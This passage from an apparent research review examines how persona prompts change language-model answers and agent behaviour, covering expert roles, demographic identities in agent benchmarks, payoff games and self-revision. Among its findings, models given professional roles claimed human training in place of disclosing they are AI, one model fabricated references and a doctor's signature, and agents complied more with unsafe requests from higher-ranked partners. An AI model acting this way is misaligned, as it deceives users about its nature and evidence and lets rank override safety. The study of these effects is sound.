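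| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 | −30.1 |

For the first three columns, Ji and colleagues divided the change on a 1-to-5 scale by five. Scores on that scale can differ by at most four, so a gain of 20 points means that the answers passed about 25 percentage points more of the checklist.

In one example, the user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline, and the response scored 1.0 for depth. With the words "as a data scientist" in the prompt, the model dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, and the depth score rose to 4.2.

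The gains in depth depend partly on answer length and on the judge. In the Qwen family, the average gain was 0.97 on the five-point scale, but only 0.36 after adjusting for longer answers. Some of the extra length may be useful content, so the adjusted figure could understate the benefit. When four judge models scored the same 200 pairs of Qwen answers, three found a gain between 0.28 and 0.37, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 0.05. However, three human annotators agreed closely with the main judge about depth. The improvement in procedure varied less across judges, from 0.49 to 0.63.

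All eight models followed instructions less well with a role, and this result doesn't depend on a judge. Llama met every constraint in 89% of requests without a role and in 59% with one. One user asked for a search pattern for mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and notes containing four commas, and noted that the pattern itself had none. Adjusting for length barely changed the estimated loss, although longer answers give a model more chances to break a rule. The fictional characters in the hundred-round dialogues showed a similar loss.

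The evidence that roles increase invented detail is much weaker. Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that roles increase unsupported specifics, but the measured changes ranged only from −2.45 to +0.91 points, and GPT-5.4 improved. In the Qwen family, the loss disappeared after adjusting for length. The judge preferred the answer without a role on this measure in most direct comparisons, so the direction is fairly consistent even though the average change is small. Individual cases can still be serious. As a "medical researcher", one model wrote a case study it had refused to write without the role, then added made-up references and a doctor's approval signature in a later turn. Nobody checked the facts across the whole experiment, so a low score indicates unsupported detail but doesn't prove that the detail is false.

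A role can add depth without improving exam results because an open request leaves the content of the answer up to the model, while a multiple-choice question requires only the right option. The phrase "as a data scientist" contains no medical information, so the warning about fluids must have come from what the model had already learned. The role changed whether the warning appeared in the answer, but a request for expert detail without a role might have done the same. The experiment didn't test this.

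By changing an answer's emphasis, a role can also make it worse for the reader. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the answers from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role for each question, ratings for expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and those for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, while those for accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. Roles helped slightly when people wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, where caution and structure are useful. They made answers worse when people wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. The average over all questions does not show most of this, since it was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one.

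### Voice and invented experience

Roles that name a real person change the voice of an answer more clearly than its judgement. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) gave a Claude model personas of four experts. On short open questions, judge models picked the right expert from the four names much more often than the 25% expected by chance, even when the persona was only one line long. But the model found at least 94% of the problems planted in engineering tasks with or without a persona, so those tasks could show almost no improvement in judgement.

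The personas also made the model less likely to admit ignorance. Without a persona, the model never attributed a wrong position to the experts when asked about 20 obscure positions they had taken. It made this error up to three times with a one-line persona, and three or four times with a longer profile written from its own memory. It made none with a profile compiled from the experts' published work. The numbers are small, but all four graders recorded the same pattern.

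A professional role most affects how models describe themselves. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models about the source and limits of their expertise, with questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Without a professional role, over 99% of the answers acknowledged in some way that the speaker was an AI. With a role, the share fell to 36.2%, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models described medical school and surgical training instead.

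These answers fit the persona, since the neurosurgeon prompt specified 25 years of experience, but they also give users a false reason to trust the advice. In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." Acknowledgements rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised them only to 26.2%.

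## Irrelevant identities: agents told their race, gender, religion or job

People assign an expert role to affect the quality of the answer, but a race, gender or religion should have no such effect. Being Hindu or female makes nobody better or worse at counting the files in a folder, so if a model's score changes reliably when the prompt names such an identity, the model has linked the identity to an unrelated skill. Some differences between simulated survey respondents are correct, because real groups differ in their opinions, but on these tasks there should be none. Jobs are less clear, since a software developer should know more about computer commands than a farmer does.

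In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this kind, giving four models 19 identities and questions from 24 datasets in subjects from mathematics to law. ChatGPT-3.5 answered no when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability. But when told to be a physically disabled person, it did significantly worse than as an able-bodied person on 23 of the 24 datasets, with an average relative drop of 33%. Of its errors as the disabled persona, 58% were refusals to answer, for example on the grounds that a disabled person could not do calculations.

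Each score was an average over nine runs, three for each of three prompt wordings. Gupta and colleagues also included a neutral persona, "Human", which scored about the same as no persona. One of the wordings told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages the model to guess what such a person can do. That may have increased the effect, but the model's guesses were still stereotypes. The models all date from 2023, and GPT-4-Turbo, the newest type, showed the least bias.

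### Twenty-three identities in five agent tasks

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) extended the test to agents. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B each took on 23 identities (three genders, six races or regions of origin, six religions and eight jobs) in five benchmarks: household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), a card game, operating-system commands and database queries.

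Before each task, the researchers inserted a short exchange. The user's message began "From now on, you are a", followed by the identity and a little context. A prewritten reply, presented as the model's own, then offered to help with any questions. Only the demographic content differed between identities. The baseline left out the exchange.

The largest effects were in the card game. The table gives the scores for race and origin, out of 100.

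| Identity | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The biggest drop, 26.2 points, came when DeepSeek was given the persona of someone from Africa. On the other four benchmarks, no racial or origin persona changed a score by more than 6.3 points.

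Some of the results match social stereotypes. GPT-4o mini completed fewer household chores when told it was a man than when given no identity, and more when told it was a woman. Of the jobs it was given, it did worst at chores as a labourer. DeepSeek did better at chores when told it was a doctor.

Many other results don't match common stereotypes. A "White" identity lowered Qwen3's card-game score by 23.8 points, more than any other race or origin did, but raised DeepSeek's by 5.8. An "Asian" identity lowered DeepSeek's score by 23.4 points, although the common stereotype credits Asian people with analytical skill. In the household tasks, Qwen3 did best as a student and got worse as a developer. DeepSeek's card-game score fell to 48.5 with a Christian identity and 53.6 with a Buddhist one, but rose above the baseline with a Jewish or traditional Chinese identity. GPT-4o mini instead gained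 modestly with the Christian identity and lost points with the traditional Chinese one.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their training data or alignment. That could explain why two models disagree, but it less easily explains why one model's scores differ so much between overlapping identities. A racial stereotype should affect such identities in much the same way, but DeepSeek scored 65.6 as a Black person and 45.0 as a person from Africa, and 77.0 as a White person and 58.7 as a person from Europe.

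### How many tasks are behind each score

Chance would produce inconsistencies like these. If a model succeeds at a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, in percentage points, is

SE = 100 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The ALFWorld scores for race and origin are all even numbers, which implies 50 tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error at GPT-4o mini's baseline of 52% is about 7 points, which is near its maximum because the standard error of a proportion is largest at one half.

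*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the collection that contains all five benchmarks, lists the size of each test set. It has 50 ALFWorld tasks, 144 operating-system tasks and 300 database tasks, and the scores that Cao and colleagues report for the last two fit those totals. Cao and colleagues probably used the same test sets for the other benchmarks too, which would mean only 20 card games. The table compares the size of each test with the largest change for any race or origin.

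| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error, at most | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 20 | 11.2 | 26.2 |
| ALFWorld | 50 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Operating system | 144 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| WebShop | 200 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Database | 300 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that personas disrupt planning and strategy more than technical work. But the planning and strategy tests are the smallest, so their scores vary more by chance.

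The household results for gender differ by only a few tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 26 of the 50 without an identity, 23 as a man, 28 as a woman and 29 as a non-binary person. Using the same tasks each time can reduce the noise, but differences this small could still be due to chance. Suppose the drop from 26 to 23 came from only three results changing, all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction 25% of the time. Getting that probability below 5% would take at least six changes, all in one direction, which is a difference of 12 percentage points.

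The card-game score combines the win rate, with a weight of 0.7, and the damage done to the opponent, with a weight of 0.3. With 20 games, its standard error is probably between 7 and 11 points, which would make DeepSeek's drop of 26.2 points between 1.7 and 2.5 standard errors of the difference between two scores. Across the 69 card-game comparisons (23 identities on three models), chance alone would produce about one difference of 2.5 standard errors or more. The researchers used deterministic decoding, but the game has random events, such as some cards' 30% chance of avoiding damage.

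An assigned identity could also lower an agent's score without worsening its strategy. An agent loses the game if it fails five times to return a legal move in the required format. Across the 27 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023, formatting errors ended 38.5% of card games. An identity could make a model less careful about format, much as roles made models break the constraints in open-ended requests.

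### The identity or the mere presence of a persona

Chance is a less convincing explanation for another pattern. Of the 18 card-game scores with a race or origin, 17 are below the baseline, and the average drop is similar in all three models (11, 12 and 14 points). A lucky baseline would make every identity look harmful, but it would have to happen three times. The inserted exchange may instead lower the score whichever identity it names. The comparison with the baseline contains two effects:

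identity − none = (identity − neutral persona) + (neutral persona − none).

The first bracket is the effect of the identity, and the second is the effect of having any persona. Cao and colleagues had no neutral persona, so they could measure only the sum.

Adding a persona can change an agent's behaviour more than the choice of persona does. *From Single to Societal* (2025) measured how often collaborating agents insisted on their first answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 59.2% of the time without a persona, 48.7% as a woman and 47.1% as a man. Someone who compared only the woman persona with no persona might mistake the gap of more than 10 points for a gender stereotype, although the two genders differed by only 1.6 points.

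A neutral persona can be simple. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) uses one prompt that instructs the model to take part in a psychology experiment "as a human participant", and another that adds an age, gender and education to the same text. Any difference in the model's responses to the two prompts comes from the demographic details or the few extra words.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) controlled for wording by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" in seven models. The paraphrases mostly scored close to the no-persona baseline, while the personas varied more, so sensitivity to wording did not explain all the variation. But every paraphrase described the model's usual role, so this control can't show the effect of taking on a different role.

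Nonsense personas, such as the names and favourite colours that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried, provide a further check. If giving a model a favourite colour lowers its score as much as giving it a race does, the drop is poor evidence of an association with race.

Leaving an attribute out of the prompt doesn't guarantee neutrality. In *Identity by Design?*, Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues had 13 models play a psychologist who writes profiles for other agents. When the prompt gave the psychologist no gender, GPT-4o mini still tended to classify the profiles as female. Giving the psychologist a gender changed the profiles' tone and often their apparent gender, though the experiment didn't test how well agents with these profiles worked. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) notes that changing one attribute can also alter choices that depend on another, if the prompt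 leaves the other open. It therefore tests the second attribute in three states: unspecified, leaning in one direction, and explicitly neutral.

### Paired tests and corrections

A stronger test would also repeat every condition, including the baseline, and correct for the number of comparisons. Testing 23 identities on three models and five benchmarks makes 345 comparisons. Even if no identity had any effect, about 17 comparisons would fall below the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

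The best 2026 study with some of these features is *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues), which gave 1,055 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B and ran hidden tests on the resulting programs. The prompt described the developer the model was helping, rather than giving the model an identity to play. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience, and the baseline had no description.

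The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the problems where two conditions give different results. When the user was a junior, non-binary Indian developer, Gemini failed 78 problems it had solved in the baseline and solved 40 it had failed, a net loss of 3.6 points (*p* = 0.0007). Eight of the 18 descriptions had *p*-values below 0.05, but only this one was below the corrected threshold of 0.0028.

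Gemini scored below its baseline of 67.6% with each of the 18 descriptions. As in the card game, the comparisons share one baseline, and the researchers ran each prompt only once. If the baseline run scored a point or two high by chance, every identity would seem to lower the score.

Comparing the descriptions with each other avoids this problem. Averaged across the published results, the loss is 2.2 points for junior developers and 1.1 for senior ones, and 1.5 for men, 1.6 for women and 1.9 for non-binary people. Experience, which a helpful programmer might reasonably take into account, therefore made the clearest difference, while gender made almost none. The identities did affect Gemini's responses, about two-thirds of which contained a culturally specific greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste".

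GPT-OSS instead improved by 3.4 to 5.7 points with every description. But about 20% of its responses are missing from the data, mostly for hard problems. The baseline is missing 275 responses and each description between 177 and 228, so the gain is difficult to interpret. If it is real, it is another case where adding a description matters more than its content.

In *More Than Just Style* (2026), which gave models personality traits through training and prompts, 56 of 72 differences in performance were still significant after a similar correction. However, a personality trait can plausibly change how a model approaches a task, so these effects are not necessarily unwanted. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) had 11 models simulate people after major life events, and varied those people's gender and continent. After correction, neither was significantly related to whether personality changed in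 the expected direction. The experiment measured only questionnaire ratings, so it can't show whether identity affects an agent's work.

The Gemini results help estimate how many tasks an agent test needs. Suppose an identity lowers a success rate of about 50% by five percentage points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level. They would need about 1,600 tasks per condition if each condition used different tasks, but about 350 if both used the same tasks and the results differed on 11% of them, as Gemini's did in the comparison above. Correcting for comparisons across many identities would raise both numbers.

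## Games with known payoffs: roles against incentives

A low score in the card game could result from poor strategy, an illegal move or bad luck. An agent's choices are easier to interpret in simpler games whose rules list what every player receives for each combination of choices. A researcher can work out what a self-interested player would do in such a game and compare the agent's choice with that. If the agent picks the self-interested action without a persona and a different action with one, the persona probably caused the change.

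### What a self-interested player would do

Two factories share a river, and each decides whether to run clean or pollute. In each cell of the table, the first number is factory A's payoff and the second is factory B's.

| | B runs clean | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A runs clean | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by polluting, and B is in the same position. Both therefore pollute and get 2, although both would get 3 if both ran clean. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In symbols, a combination *s* is an equilibrium if

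*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every alternative action *a*. Here *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff, *s*ᵢ is the player's own choice and *s*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's choices.

If the government fines each polluter 2 points, polluting beside a clean neighbour brings 2 points instead of 4, and polluting beside another polluter brings 0. Running clean is now better by a point whatever the neighbour does, so the equilibrium moves to both running clean. An agent that follows the payoffs will switch to running clean once the fine is introduced. A fair test needs both games, because an agent that always prefers to run clean will look irrational in the first and rational in the second.

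### Four stakeholders and 53 stories

*When Personas Override Payoffs* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) used both kinds of game. Its four players are an industrialist (pollute or produce cleanly), a government (regulate or not), an environmental activist (campaign or stay quiet) and a citizen (buy green or buy cheap). One model played all four, with a separate prompt for each. GPT-5-mini wrote the 53 stories that set the scene, and the researchers kept only those that matched the intended payoffs. In one story, an embargo on green technology makes polluting seven times as profitable as before. In another, a global carbon tax wipes out polluters' profits. In 12 stories, the equilibrium was for all four players to choose the damaging action, and in the other 41 it was for all of them to choose the green one.

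The experiment independently varied whether prompts used personas and whether they showed the payoffs. Persona prompts described a stakeholder's motives, while the other prompts described a player in a strategic game and asked for a best response to the other players' expected actions. Visible payoffs appeared in a table covering all 16 combinations of choices. When the payoffs were hidden, the model had to infer them from the story. Four small open-weight models went through every story five times in each condition.

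In one of the visible tables, for a debt crisis, the industrialist gets between 9.5 and 15 points for polluting and at most 3 for clean production. The researchers call the outcome where every player chooses the damaging option a tragedy of the commons, but this industrialist, unlike the two factories, does far better in that outcome (15 points) than when every player chooses the green option (3 points).

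The table shows how often each group of four reached the equilibrium, in per cent.

| Model | Payoffs | Damaging equilibrium: persona | Damaging: none | Green equilibrium: persona | Green: none | All stories: persona | All: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hidden | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97.6 | 77.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Visible | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 77.0 | 72.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Hidden | 0 | 0 | 100 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 75.8 |
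| Mistral-7B | Visible | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 50.2 | 69.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden | 6.7 | 6.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Visible | 0 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 52.7 | 75.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hidden | 0 | 0 | 89.3 | 96.1 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Visible | 0 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 57.7 | 33.2 |

With personas, no model reached the damaging equilibrium in more than 6.7% of runs. The two Qwen models reached it in 65% and 90% of runs, but only without personas and with visible payoffs. Llama and Mistral didn't reach it in any condition, so the experiment can't show that personas prevented it in those models.

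Over all the stories, removing personas lowered the rate of reaching the equilibrium in six of the eight rows, by as much as 31 points. But a group that always chose green would reach the equilibrium in 41 of 53 stories, or 77.4%, the same rate as Llama and Mistral with personas and hidden payoffs. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of stories. If the two kinds of story counted equally, Qwen2.5-32B with visible payoffs would score 37% with personas and 53% without, reversing the ranking in the table.

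Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the combination of removing personas and showing payoffs makes strategic reasoning possible in the Qwen models. The results for the green stories cast doubt on this. In the condition where Qwen2.5-32B found 90% of the damaging equilibria, it found only 16.6% of the green ones, and a model that could read the payoffs should have found both. A general bias towards the damaging actions would produce the same two figures. The personas may also have biased the models towards one kind of answer, as Abdullahi and colleagues' emergency-physician role did.

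The measure is also all or nothing, because one player out of four can break an equilibrium. If an activist always campaigned while the other three always maximised their payoffs, the group would score 0% in the damaging stories. Something like this probably happened, since all 240 runs of those stories with personas and visible payoffs contained at least one green choice and one damaging choice. In one published example, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with a persona polluted and cited the payoffs of 15.0 and 14.0 as the reason. The title's claim that personas override payoffs is therefore too strong for individual players, though it holds for groups.

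The damaging stories are also few. The 60 runs per model and condition come from 12 stories, each repeated five times at a low temperature. The repeats are therefore far from independent, but they were analysed as independent in the significance tests. A jump from 0% to 90% would still be significant under a stricter test. It is unclear whether current models would show the same jump, since all four models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

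### Stereotype, training or obedience

One explanation for the low rates with personas is that models stereotype the roles, so that any activist campaigns and any government regulates, whatever the payoff. Another is that models lean towards outcomes people approve of, whichever role they are playing, as an artifact of alignment. The simplest is that models are following the prompt. The activist's prompt describes someone who organises pressure for ambitious climate action and who risks losing momentum by staying silent, which amounts to giving the model a goal that campaigning serves.

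If models miss the equilibrium only because they are following their assigned roles, they have not made an error. *Nash* behaviour means maximising the payoffs in the table, but the prompt gave the activist a different goal. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), which concerns agents doing audit work, makes the related point that a language-model agent has nothing to gain or lose. The payoff table is just text in the prompt, and a model has no reason to rank it above the role unless instructed to. An activist who accepts a lower payoff to campaign may be what a team wants when simulating a climate negotiation, but not when using agents to find the equilibrium.

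The explanations predict different results if a researcher changes the experiment.

| Change | Stereotyped roles | Alignment artifact | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the role but leave out its motives | Choices stay the same | Every role leans green | Choices move towards the payoffs |
| Keep the role and add "maximise your own payoff" | Choices stay the same | Damaging choices stay rare | Choices follow the payoffs |
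| Add a role that wants pollution to a story where green pays | It pollutes | It chooses green | It pollutes |

In the published results, when payoffs were hidden, every agent in the groups with personas chose green in 28% to 58% of runs where the damaging outcome was the equilibrium. The industrialist therefore chose clean production in those runs, which fits neither the stereotype of a factory owner nor a description that says "You prefer profitability and flexibility". One Qwen2.5-7B industrialist acknowledged that polluting paid better in the short term, then chose clean production on grounds of sustainability and corporate responsibility. This looks most like an alignment artifact. Groups without personas also went all green in 15% to 27% of these runs, so part of the tendency was present without personas. The action names may have encouraged it, since the polluting option was labelled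 "Maximize profit via lax pollution controls" both with and without personas.

Making the payoffs visible eliminated the all-green outcomes and left only mixed groups. An industrialist polluting while an activist campaigns would fit either obedience or stereotyped roles, which can't be distinguished from the group rates alone.

Comparing the persona and no-persona conditions doesn't settle the question either, because the no-persona condition removed the role and added a goal. Its prompt included an explicit request for a Nash equilibrium, while the published template for a stakeholder contains the role, the story and an instruction to decide on an action. Manoranjan and Gaikwad write that the prompts with visible payoffs also included a request for an equilibrium. If so, the agents with personas had two instructions that could conflict, and the results show which one they followed. A better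 comparison would give both groups the same goal or give neither group a goal.

As further evidence, the researchers counted words in the explanations that accompanied each choice. When Qwen2.5-32B had no persona and was shown the payoffs, 99.7% of its explanations contained game-theory terms, which the researchers interpret as a shift from identity to optimisation. But the prompt in that condition already used such terms, so the model could have been repeating them. The required format also put the action before the explanation, so the explanation can't have led to the choice.

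### Selfish personas and human players

The environmental game had no human players, so it can't show whether people in the same roles would follow the payoffs. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people in the ultimatum game, in which two players divide €40. The proposer either offers an even split or offers the responder €8 and keeps €32. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept €8, and a selfish proposer who expects this will offer €8.

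Seventeen open-weight models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, played both roles under five descriptions. These ranged from someone who puts fairness before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and may enjoy others' suffering. The descriptions came from research on the "dark factor" of personality, a general tendency to benefit oneself at others' expense. The human figures came from earlier experiments, in which 4,166 people made the same choices about imaginary money and completed a questionnaire on this trait.

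Among proposers, the share of fair offers fell between the least and the most selfish level for both agents (from 91% to 17%) and people (from 90% to 34%). In smaller tests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always made the fair offer at the two least selfish levels and never at the other three. This abrupt change resembles the exaggeration in the personality questionnaires of Xiao and colleagues. The same caution applies, because a prompt that calls someone ruthless may describe a more extreme person than a high questionnaire score does.

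Agents made fair offers 49% of the time and people 81%, but this gap doesn't show that models are more selfish. The researchers spread the agents evenly over the five levels, while most of the people must have scored near the low end to make fair offers so often.

Among responders, agents and people accepted the unfair offer at almost the same average rate (80% and 81%), but their acceptance varied differently with selfishness. Among people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the least to the most selfish level. Spite may explain why more selfish people rejected the offer more often, since the dark factor includes spite and rejecting the offer costs the proposer €32. Among agents, acceptance rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% at the middle one, then fell to 75% at the highest. Five models accepted every offer, and the choice of model explained 42% of the variation in responders'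 decisions, compared with only 4% for the level of selfishness.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality has less effect on responders because €8 or nothing is a clear choice, while a proposer has to guess how the other player will react. They also suggest that the fall in acceptance at the highest levels could come from safety training that resists extreme selfishness. If so, proposers should have shown the same resistance, but their fair offers did not recover at those levels. The description itself could explain the fall more simply, since someone who enjoys others' suffering might well give up €8 to cost a greedy proposer €32.

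Results from a second set of prompts also suggest that the models were following instructions. These prompts explained what each level meant for each role, telling selfish responders that €8 is better than nothing and fair-minded ones that greed should not go unpunished. In the five models that received both sets, the average correlation between selfishness and acceptance changed from −0.29 to +0.46. The correlation in people is −0.31, so following the new prompts made the models less like people. A researcher could instead tune the prompts until the agents' play matched human data, but a match in one game may not carry over to another.

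The proposers' choices also limit how much an alignment artifact can explain. Most models, including the two GPT models, readily made selfish offers when the description called for them. But keeping an extra €12 of imaginary money is only mildly selfish, and a model may still avoid choices with more serious consequences, such as polluting a river.

The personas changed responders' justifications more consistently than their decisions. Across both roles, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% at the lowest level of selfishness to 9% at the highest, and responders' language shifted along with proposers'. This difference between language and decisions resembles the one between questionnaire answers and behaviour in other tasks. Here too, the model stated its decision before justifying it. Each game lasted a single round, so the agents had no past rounds to reflect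 on.

### Higher and lower rank

Some personas define a relationship as well as a person. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) paired agents of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they checked. These conversations had no payoffs, so the benchmark was the same kind of exchange with the ranks reversed.

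In one test, one agent tried to change the other's mind, starting with lines from an existing set of persuasive dialogues. Across six models, including GPT-5, persuaders succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when they held the higher rank. In a second test, one agent made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. Agents complied with 5% to 8% of requests from lower-ranked partners and 7% to 12% from higher-ranked ones. Both effects are in the same direction as those in classic experiments on human obedience to authority, but the differences are small.

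The effect on persuasion was weaker in larger models. In Llama 3.1, the gap was 6.1 points with 8 billion parameters and 1.6 with 70 billion. The gap may not be due purely to deference, because the models wrote the rest of the argument themselves, and a simulated principal may argue more forcefully than a simulated teacher. Instructing GPT-5 to show no such effect reduced its gap from 2.5 points to 0.2, but also reduced successful persuasion to less than 2% for both ranks.

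Vijjini and colleagues also tested whether preference tuning causes these effects by comparing versions of two models with and without it. Preference tuning is a stage of post-training that uses judgements about which of two replies is better. The effects of rank on persuasion and unsafe compliance did not differ significantly between versions, which is evidence against preference tuning as the source. They attribute the effects mainly to pretraining and the context of the conversation. However, all the versions had already been trained to follow instructions, so deference could also have come from that earlier stage of post-training.

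*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* notes that other studies have found inconsistent results on whether a challenger's rank matters. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the authority behind a stated norm, from a casual remark by a few people to an order from executives. Average conformity across eight models stayed between 80% and 88% and did not rise with the level of authority. The agents seem to have responded to the stated expectation regardless of who stated it.

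Rank can also come with real powers. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared two teams that had the same roles, prompts and models and differed only in whether a manager agent had authority over the workers. The team without this authority produced more useful output (Cohen's *d* = 0.42) and clearer writing (*d* = 0.34), while the hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens.

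## Second-pass experiments: whether reflection improves answers

Reflection steps became popular in 2023, largely because of two sets of results. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion, in which an agent writes itself a lesson after a failed attempt. Their agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks, and they reported a gain of 22 percentage points over strong baselines. Reflexion also added 20 points on questions about Wikipedia articles and solved 91% of the Python problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, and reported an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks.

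The gains from Self-Refine varied by task. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised chat replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time, but accuracy on school mathematics rose by at most 0.2 points. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, accuracy rose by 5 points or more.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

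Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several of the reported gains came from the design of the experiments. In some of them, including the Wikipedia questions, the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising once it was right. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. A second pass changes accuracy by

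Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*,

where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the second pass corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. An answer key sets *h* to zero, because right answers never go through a second pass. Accuracy then can't fall, and even random guesses would raise it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA). The last column shows accuracy after two rounds of revision in which the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

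| Model and test | First answer | Revision with answer key | Revision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Llama-2 lost even more, falling from 62.0% to 36.5% in mathematics. Huang and colleagues also objected to two of the usual comparisons. First, revision uses several model calls, so a fair baseline should use the same number. In one such test, a majority vote over nine independent answers raised GPT-3.5's score from 76.7% to 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model reached 83.0% with nine responses. Second, in a Self-Refine task that required a sentence containing a long list of concepts, the initial prompt explained the requirement less fully than the feedback prompt did. With full instructions from the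 start, the first draft scored 81.8, compared with the 67.0 that revision had originally achieved, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

### The same items for people and models

These losses could be due to the models or to the tasks, since people might do no better on a second look. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (July 2026) gave the same items and instructions to five models and to non-expert crowdworkers. Each participant answered once, then saw the item again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or change that answer. The earlier answer was the participant's own (self-revision), came from another participant of the same type, human or model (peer-revision), or came from a participant of the other type (cross-revision).

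In the first of three tasks, participants read 908 film reviews and estimated each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. In the second, they read 709 mathematics questions, each with a chosen answer that could be wrong, and picked the line of reasoning that led to that answer. In the third, they answered questions about the order of events in 250 short texts. In the table, film error is the average squared difference between the estimated and true ratings, so lower is better. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

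| Reviser | Film error | Mathematics | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

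On film ratings, all five models got worse, by between 5.1% (Mistral) and 29.2% (Claude), while people's error fell by 17.8%. People had more room to improve because their initial error was larger. But in mathematics, they started level with Claude and gained five points, while Claude lost more than one point.

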